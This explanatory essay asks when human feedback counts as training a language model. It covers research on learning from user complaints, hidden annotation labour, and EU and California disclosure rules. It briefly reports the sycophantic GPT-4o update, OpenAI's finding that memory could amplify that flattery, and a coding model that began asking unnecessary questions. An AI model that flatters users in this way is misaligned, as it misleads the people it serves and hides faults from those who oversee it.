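Suppose the review of the lawyer's contract said "no dates require action", and the model gave "no" a probability of 60%. Given her complaint about the renewal date, the model lowers that probability to 3%. The signal is ln(0.03/0.60), or −3.0, so training makes the word much less likely in that position. A token whose probability rose from 20% to 30% would get +0.4. The updated model should be more likely to behave as if it had received the complaint in advance.

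Researchers trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on every test, but only slightly. For example, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The answers in these conversations came from older OpenAI models, so a company that trained on reactions to its own model's answers might get different results.

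Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that earlier research underestimated user feedback because it relied on AI judges. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model insert errors. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Models then revised the faulty answers with or without simulated user feedback.

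A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. A small model improved much more, from 42.7% to 77.9%. On real complaints, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

The researchers then compared the two revisions only in cases where the one made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without it did not. On real complaints, an AI judge preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, apparently because it gave more weight to general improvements in style than to the fix. The results with inserted errors are more reliable, because human checks of whether a problem had been fixed agreed well with the automatic assessments for inserted errors (kappa = 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). Even with inserted errors, the judge preferred the large model's fixed answer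 only 54.6% of the time.

This matters for the attempt to replace human labels with AI feedback. In another test, a model judging answers chose the correct one 72.2% of the time when the errors were ones it couldn't fix without help, compared with 87.7% when it could fix them by itself. User complaints may therefore be most valuable where AI feedback is least reliable. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers and didn't train one on the complaints, so the study shows that the complaints contain useful information but not how much of it a model would retain from training.

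### Correction and memory without new weights

When the lawyer tells the model about the renewal date, it can use that context to correct the review immediately, but it may miss the date in a similar contract in a new conversation the next day. A developer could also use her message for training later, which could affect other people's reviews months afterwards.

Memory features extend the immediate effect to later conversations. The product might store a note that the lawyer wants every renewal date listed, and add it to the context whenever she opens a new chat. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish "context injection", which includes prompts and document retrieval, from "parametric update", which changes the weights. A stored note is context injection, however long the product keeps it.

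Training can still affect how well a model uses such notes. Jin and colleagues tested this by putting a user's persona in the prompt. With the original Llama model, the persona raised the win rate for personalisation only from 38.2% to 39.8%. After the model was trained with feedback and personas, adding the persona raised the rate from 54.6% to 62.5%. The win rate for following instructions fell by 1.4 points with the original model and 1.0 point with the trained one, apparently because a persona can distract a model from the user's request.

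Memory may also worsen a model's faults. OpenAI found that memory increased the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the model's context with a new system prompt on Sunday night, then replaced the faulty weights with a rollback on Monday.

The difference also matters when a user wants to delete something. If the lawyer deletes a note about renewal dates, the product can leave it out of her next conversation, but deleting the chat itself would not reverse any training that had already used it.

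## Whether human input counts as training or as continuing interaction

A lawyer has reason to care whether a message counted as training or only as using the product, because deleting a chat doesn't undo training. The question also matters to a safety tester who wants to know whether last month's results still hold, and to anyone deciding how much credit a model deserves for a result. People draw the line in at least two places, and some deny that a useful line exists.

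### Three answers

The simplest answer is that human input is training if and only if it changes the model's weights. The developer can check this, partly by comparing two weight files. The test also identifies the inputs that can affect every user of the next version, and a company can't avoid it by calling its training "product improvement".

An annotator's comparison usually affects the language model indirectly, through a reward model, so the test should count any input that reaches the weights through a training run. Selection is harder to classify. Suppose a developer has 16 finished versions of a model and releases the one that graders like best. No gradient step used the grades, but they still determined which weights users get. A single choice among 16 versions carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, far less than thousands of comparisons can, so it seems reasonable to call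 it testing. But the difference is one of degree, and a developer that selected often enough would in effect be training the model.

Another answer, the commissioning test, counts input as training if the developer commissioned it and as continuing interaction if a user gave it while using the product. People can apply this test when the input is given, whereas nobody knows then whether the developer will ever train on it. The test also matches what people think they are doing. An annotator knows she is working on a model, follows instructions and expects to be paid, while a user just wants help with a task, such as reviewing a contract. The data differ too, because annotators answer questions that the developer chose, while users give input as they work on their own problems.

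Writers on hidden labour think the distinction between training and continuing interaction is misleading. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) drew on a five-year study of people in India and the United States who do small paid tasks online. They found that the same workforce did both kinds of work. Justin, a stay-at-home father, labelled pictures of "camelback couches" so that search engines could learn to recognise them. Joan, in Houston, judged pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive, because software couldn't reliably do it.

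Gray and Suri argue that each attempt to remove human labour creates more of it, because when software learns one task, engineers give the workers another that it can't yet do. They call this the "paradox of automation's last mile", the last mile being the part of a job that people can do and software can't. Fabian Ferrari, an Oxford researcher, told the New Statesman that AI systems are "always in a state of becoming rather than being". On this view, describing training as a phase that ends at launch mostly hides the people who work afterwards.

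Their examples are old, and current models can recognise a couch without human help. But the later shift from simple labels to tasks and rubrics written by experts fits the pattern fairly well.

### Six cases

The three answers are easier to compare using particular cases. Gray and Suri give an example of a person taking over a live task. An Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so his selfie no longer matches the photo on file and software suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad, an imagined character based on people they met, compares the two photos while a timer runs and clicks "okay", and the driver picks up his passenger. They report that such checks decided about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

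| Case | Does it change the weights? | Who asked for it? | Hidden-labour view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor ranks an unreleased model's outputs | Yes, if the developer trains on the rankings | The developer | Work on which the product will rest |
| A contractor grades a released model's chats | Only if the grades go into a training run | The developer | The same work, continued after launch |
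| A user's thumbs-down later goes into training | Yes | Nobody, since the user gave it in use | Unpaid upkeep |
| A user corrects the model within one chat | No | Nobody, since the user gave it in use | The user finishes the model's job |
| Users' reactions give a product new weights every few hours | Yes | Nobody, since users gave them in use | A product that is never finished |
| A person takes over a live task | No, unless a record of it trains a later model | The company that runs the service | A person does what the product appears to do |

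The weights test and the commissioning test clearly agree only about the rankings before release and the correction within a chat. They disagree about the thumbs-down and the frequently updated product because users change the weights in those cases, although nobody hired them.

They can also disagree about the contractor who grades a released model's chats. Katya, who graded language learners' conversations for Mercor, may not have known whether the customer trained on her grades or only used them to monitor quality. On the weights test, whether she was doing training work depends on a decision somebody else made later. The same goes for annotators whose comparisons, according to Lambert, developers bought but never used in a final model, though it would be odd to say they hadn't done training work.

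The case of the shaved driver shows a problem with the commissioning test. A company paid for the worker's click, but only to find out whether the driver could drive that day. If every paid contribution counted as training, call-centre work would too. The test must therefore cover only input that a developer commissioned to improve a model, though the purpose of an input can change. Gray and Suri say that the engineers who build such platforms aim to use the data from each round to automate more. If the company later trained its photo-matching software on the worker's answer, the click would have served both to check the driver and to train a model.

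Training and use remain separate even in Cursor's Composer, which gets new weights every few hours. Each programmer works with fixed weights, so her reaction to an edit can affect a version that comes out about five hours later, but not the edit in front of her. Training and use would merge if a model adjusted its weights during a conversation, because a user's correction would then be training as soon as it was typed.

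The hidden-labour view treats all six cases as parts of one continuing effort. This helps identify people the other tests leave out, such as the worker in Hyderabad, but it doesn't help a developer decide which inputs require a new safety test. The view also depends on the factual claim that a deployed system needs human work that never stops, which can be checked fairly directly.

### A model on a disconnected laptop

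Suppose the lawyer downloads an open-weight model to her laptop, turns off the internet connection and asks it to review the supply agreement. The laptop needs only the model file and the contract, so she would get the same review even if every annotator in the world had stopped work that morning. The driver, however, would still be suspended if the worker in Hyderabad had stopped work.

So a system can depend on other people's labour at the moment of use, but it doesn't have to. If the hidden-labour view covers every deployed model, this is a clear counterexample. The file does contain the results of earlier work, including demonstrations and comparisons by people who may have left the industry years ago. But that work is finished, and the system depends on it much as the lawyer depends on the people who wrote her old textbooks.

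Gray and Suri could reply that they were writing about services, and that most people don't use a file on a laptop. According to a labour-law review of their book on Jotwell, they sometimes include all sorts of platform workers, but the term "ghost work" best fits unseen staff who supply judgment inside a running computation. I think the laptop experiment doesn't refute this narrower claim. A chatbot company may employ people to review flagged conversations or handle complaints, and disconnecting the laptop cuts it off from both those workers and the company. The experiment shows that the model can answer without them, but not how well the company's service would run if they left.

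It also leaves open what keeping a model current requires. The weights on the laptop stay the same while the world they describe changes. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answers to them stay the same, as when the lawyer's clients start signing contracts for AI services instead of software. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a new statute makes an ordinary liability cap unenforceable. Repairing concept drift typically takes labelled data and costs a lot.

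If a share $d$ of the relevant rules changes each year, the share of a frozen model's originally correct answers that are still correct after $t$ years is about

$$(1-d)^t$$

With $d$ = 5%, that is 86% after three years. The lawyer would probably not notice from the tone of the reviews, which would be as confident as before.

Someone has to supply the new information, but it doesn't have to be an annotator. The lawyer can paste the statute into the context herself, or the developer can train a later version on newly published legal text. Whether a model stays current mainly through paid labelling, new text or its users depends on the developer's methods, which can't be determined from the laptop example.

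### How European rules draw the line

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that train general-purpose models, so it has to define training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

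The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before and after release. If a developer trains a released model on a year of thumbs-down ratings, the weights change, but the Commission still counts it as the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers merge, compress and distil models in ways that make it hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

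Its definition of training compute is closer to the weights test. Calculations that contribute directly to updating the weights always count. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk once their training exceeds 10²⁵ calculations, must also count most other computation that adds to the model's capabilities. If a model generates 100 private training examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

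But providers may leave out the computation used for training a reward model, evaluating the model and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. An annotator's comparison therefore adds nothing to the total when it is used to train the reward model, though the reinforcement learning that follows does. Human hours don't count either, so two models with the same compute fall on the same side of the threshold even if one had the help of a thousand more experts.

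Different rules apply when an outside company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For many language models, it estimates compute as

$$C \approx 6 \, P \, D$$

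where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For fine-tuning that updates the same model in the ordinary way, $P$ cancels, so a third of the compute means about a third of the tokens.

If the lawyer's firm fine-tunes an open-weight model that was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens. That is about 8.3 billion memos of 600 tokens each, which is more than any firm will write. Reinforcement learning could reach the threshold more easily, because a model may make thousands of long attempts at each task that an expert writes.

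InstructGPT suggests that even a smaller modification can have a large effect. Its training on demonstrations and preferences used only about 1.8% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. If an outside company had done this work under today's guidelines, the compute used would have been far below the indicator, even though annotators strongly preferred the result. Afdideh and colleagues cite a similar objection from Hacker and Holweg, that a threshold based on compute may miss techniques that edit a model's knowledge or steer its internal activity. These techniques can change behaviour substantially with almost no compute.

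The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a small modification with a large effect might still count. When a company fine-tunes a model through the original provider's interface, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

### User data in the training summary

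The European Commission's template for public training summaries uses something like both tests. Providers have to cover data from every stage of training, but they needn't list material that a model only receives as input while answering, such as retrieved documents, "unless the model actively learns from this input data". Under this rule, the lawyer's contract comes within the summary's scope only once the developer trains on it.

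The template then sorts training data partly by who asked for it. In the section on user data, providers must state separately whether they trained on interactions with the model and on interactions with their other products. Labels from people the provider commissioned go in a section for other sources, along with human data for reinforcement learning. If the lawyer's firm paid for a version fine-tuned on its own memos, those memos would not count as user data, because the template excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

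Some data fit both sections. Katya's grades, for example, were commissioned labels on user-supplied conversations. When a dataset fits several categories, the Commission tells providers to report it only under the most relevant one (except for synthetic data), so a reader of the summary might learn about the conversations or the grades but not both.

A provider that keeps training a released model has to update its summary every six months, or sooner if new data require a materially significant change. A developer releasing a version every five hours would release about 876 in six months. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one summary can cover many versions if its content is the same for all of them. A provider that fails to publish a summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

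A complete summary doesn't make the training lawful. The Commission says that providers remain responsible for collecting and processing data lawfully under data protection and copyright law, and that the summary doesn't replace what they must tell people about the use of their personal data.

### California's broader definition

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI they offer to Californians. It defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. A rubric that the lawyer wrote only to test a model would therefore count as training data in California, even though it was never used to change the model's weights. The Commission, by contrast, lets providers leave the computation for such tests out of their totals.

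Developers must post the documentation before they release a new system or a substantial modification of one. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The law covers systems and services as well as models, so a new system prompt or search tool might qualify even if the weights don't change. The law sets no numerical threshold for a material change, so it is arguable whether updates with effects as modest as those Cursor reported for Composer would qualify.

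The required documentation includes the types of labels in a dataset, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the dataset contains personal information, and whether collection is still going on. The law doesn't require a separate account of user feedback like the one in the European template.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has challenged the law in court. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law unlawfully compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block enforcement while the case continues, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge found that xAI had relied on generalizations and hypotheticals and had not shown that it was likely to win.

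The appeal could affect other disclosure laws as well. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court seemed sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

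### Whether an old safety test still holds

A safety test is direct evidence only about the system tested. On the weights test, every training run produces a new system, so the developer needs a reason to think the old results still apply. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which did well on OpenAI's standard tests, shows why developers can't assume this.

A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, as OpenAI intended when it used one to try to reduce the flattery. For safety, it matters whether anything that affects behaviour has changed, including the prompt, the tools and the filters. California's definition suits this purpose better than the weights test does.

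Under the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle, providers of the most powerful models must keep assessing risks throughout, so one early test is not enough to cover every later version. They must take ongoing measures, and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but they decide how much testing each update needs.

Frequent updates make the decision harder. If each update has a probability $q$ of introducing a serious fault that the routine tests miss, and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such fault in $n$ updates is

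$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ = 0.1% and 876 updates, the chance of at least one faulty update is 58%. A developer could reasonably consider each update safe and still be wrong to assume that six months of updates are safe. This calculation treats updates as independent, which real ones aren't. Quick feedback may also expose some faults within hours, as it did when Composer began asking unnecessary questions, though users are much less likely to report a fault they enjoy.

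### Consent and pay

The commissioning test is better for deciding pay. A contractor who ranks 500 answers has done the work whether or not the developer trains on the rankings. If her pay depended on a change in the weights, she would bear the risk that the developer doesn't use her rankings.

Many of the workers Gray and Suri studied had much weaker protection than this. Joan earned about $40 in an average ten-hour day. In the Uber example, a reviewer checks the worker's verdict, and if it falls short, the worker gets nothing and has no real way to complain. Gray and Suri wrote in 2019 that such jobs had no established legal status. The hidden-labour view is strongest here, because workers who complete live tasks may never work on a training set, so people debating training data can easily overlook them.

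For consent, it matters more whether a user's input changes the model's weights, because she can't easily withdraw her influence on a model that has already learned from her. The developer therefore has to settle consent before the training run, and to be honest with her, it has to tell her no later than when it knows it might use her input. Frequent model updates shorten the time she has to change her mind from months to hours.

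The lawyer also can't consent for everyone involved. The supply agreement belongs to her client and names a supplier, and neither of them chose the setting in her account, so it is a poor guide to what they would accept.

It is less clear whether users deserve payment. A developer could argue that they get a better product in return, which seems fair for a programmer whose rejection of suggestions makes the next version less annoying. The argument is less convincing when the user is a lawyer whose corrections contain the kind of professional judgment that the developer pays other lawyers for by the hour. Both kinds of correction might have the same effect on the weights, and the only difference behind the pay is that the developer asked for one and not the other.

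### Whether the model did it alone

Every model's results depend on earlier human work, but that doesn't rule out crediting the model. A lawyer gets credit for passing the bar exam, even though other people wrote her casebooks and marked her essays, because she sat the exam by herself. She would lose that credit if her professor had given her answers during the exam.

The same distinction applies to models, and it depends on whether anyone helped during the task. Suppose a company sells automatic contract reviews. Out of 1,000 agreements, its model handles 900 correctly and passes the other 100 to staff, who get 80 right. The company can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for the service, but the model alone is 90% accurate, and that is the accuracy a customer who downloaded the weights would get.

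Help from users counts too. The models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested fixed more errors with user feedback than without it. The error-fixing rate with feedback applies when someone can tell the model what went wrong, so it would be the wrong figure for predicting how the model will do when the lawyer leaves it to review 200 contracts overnight.
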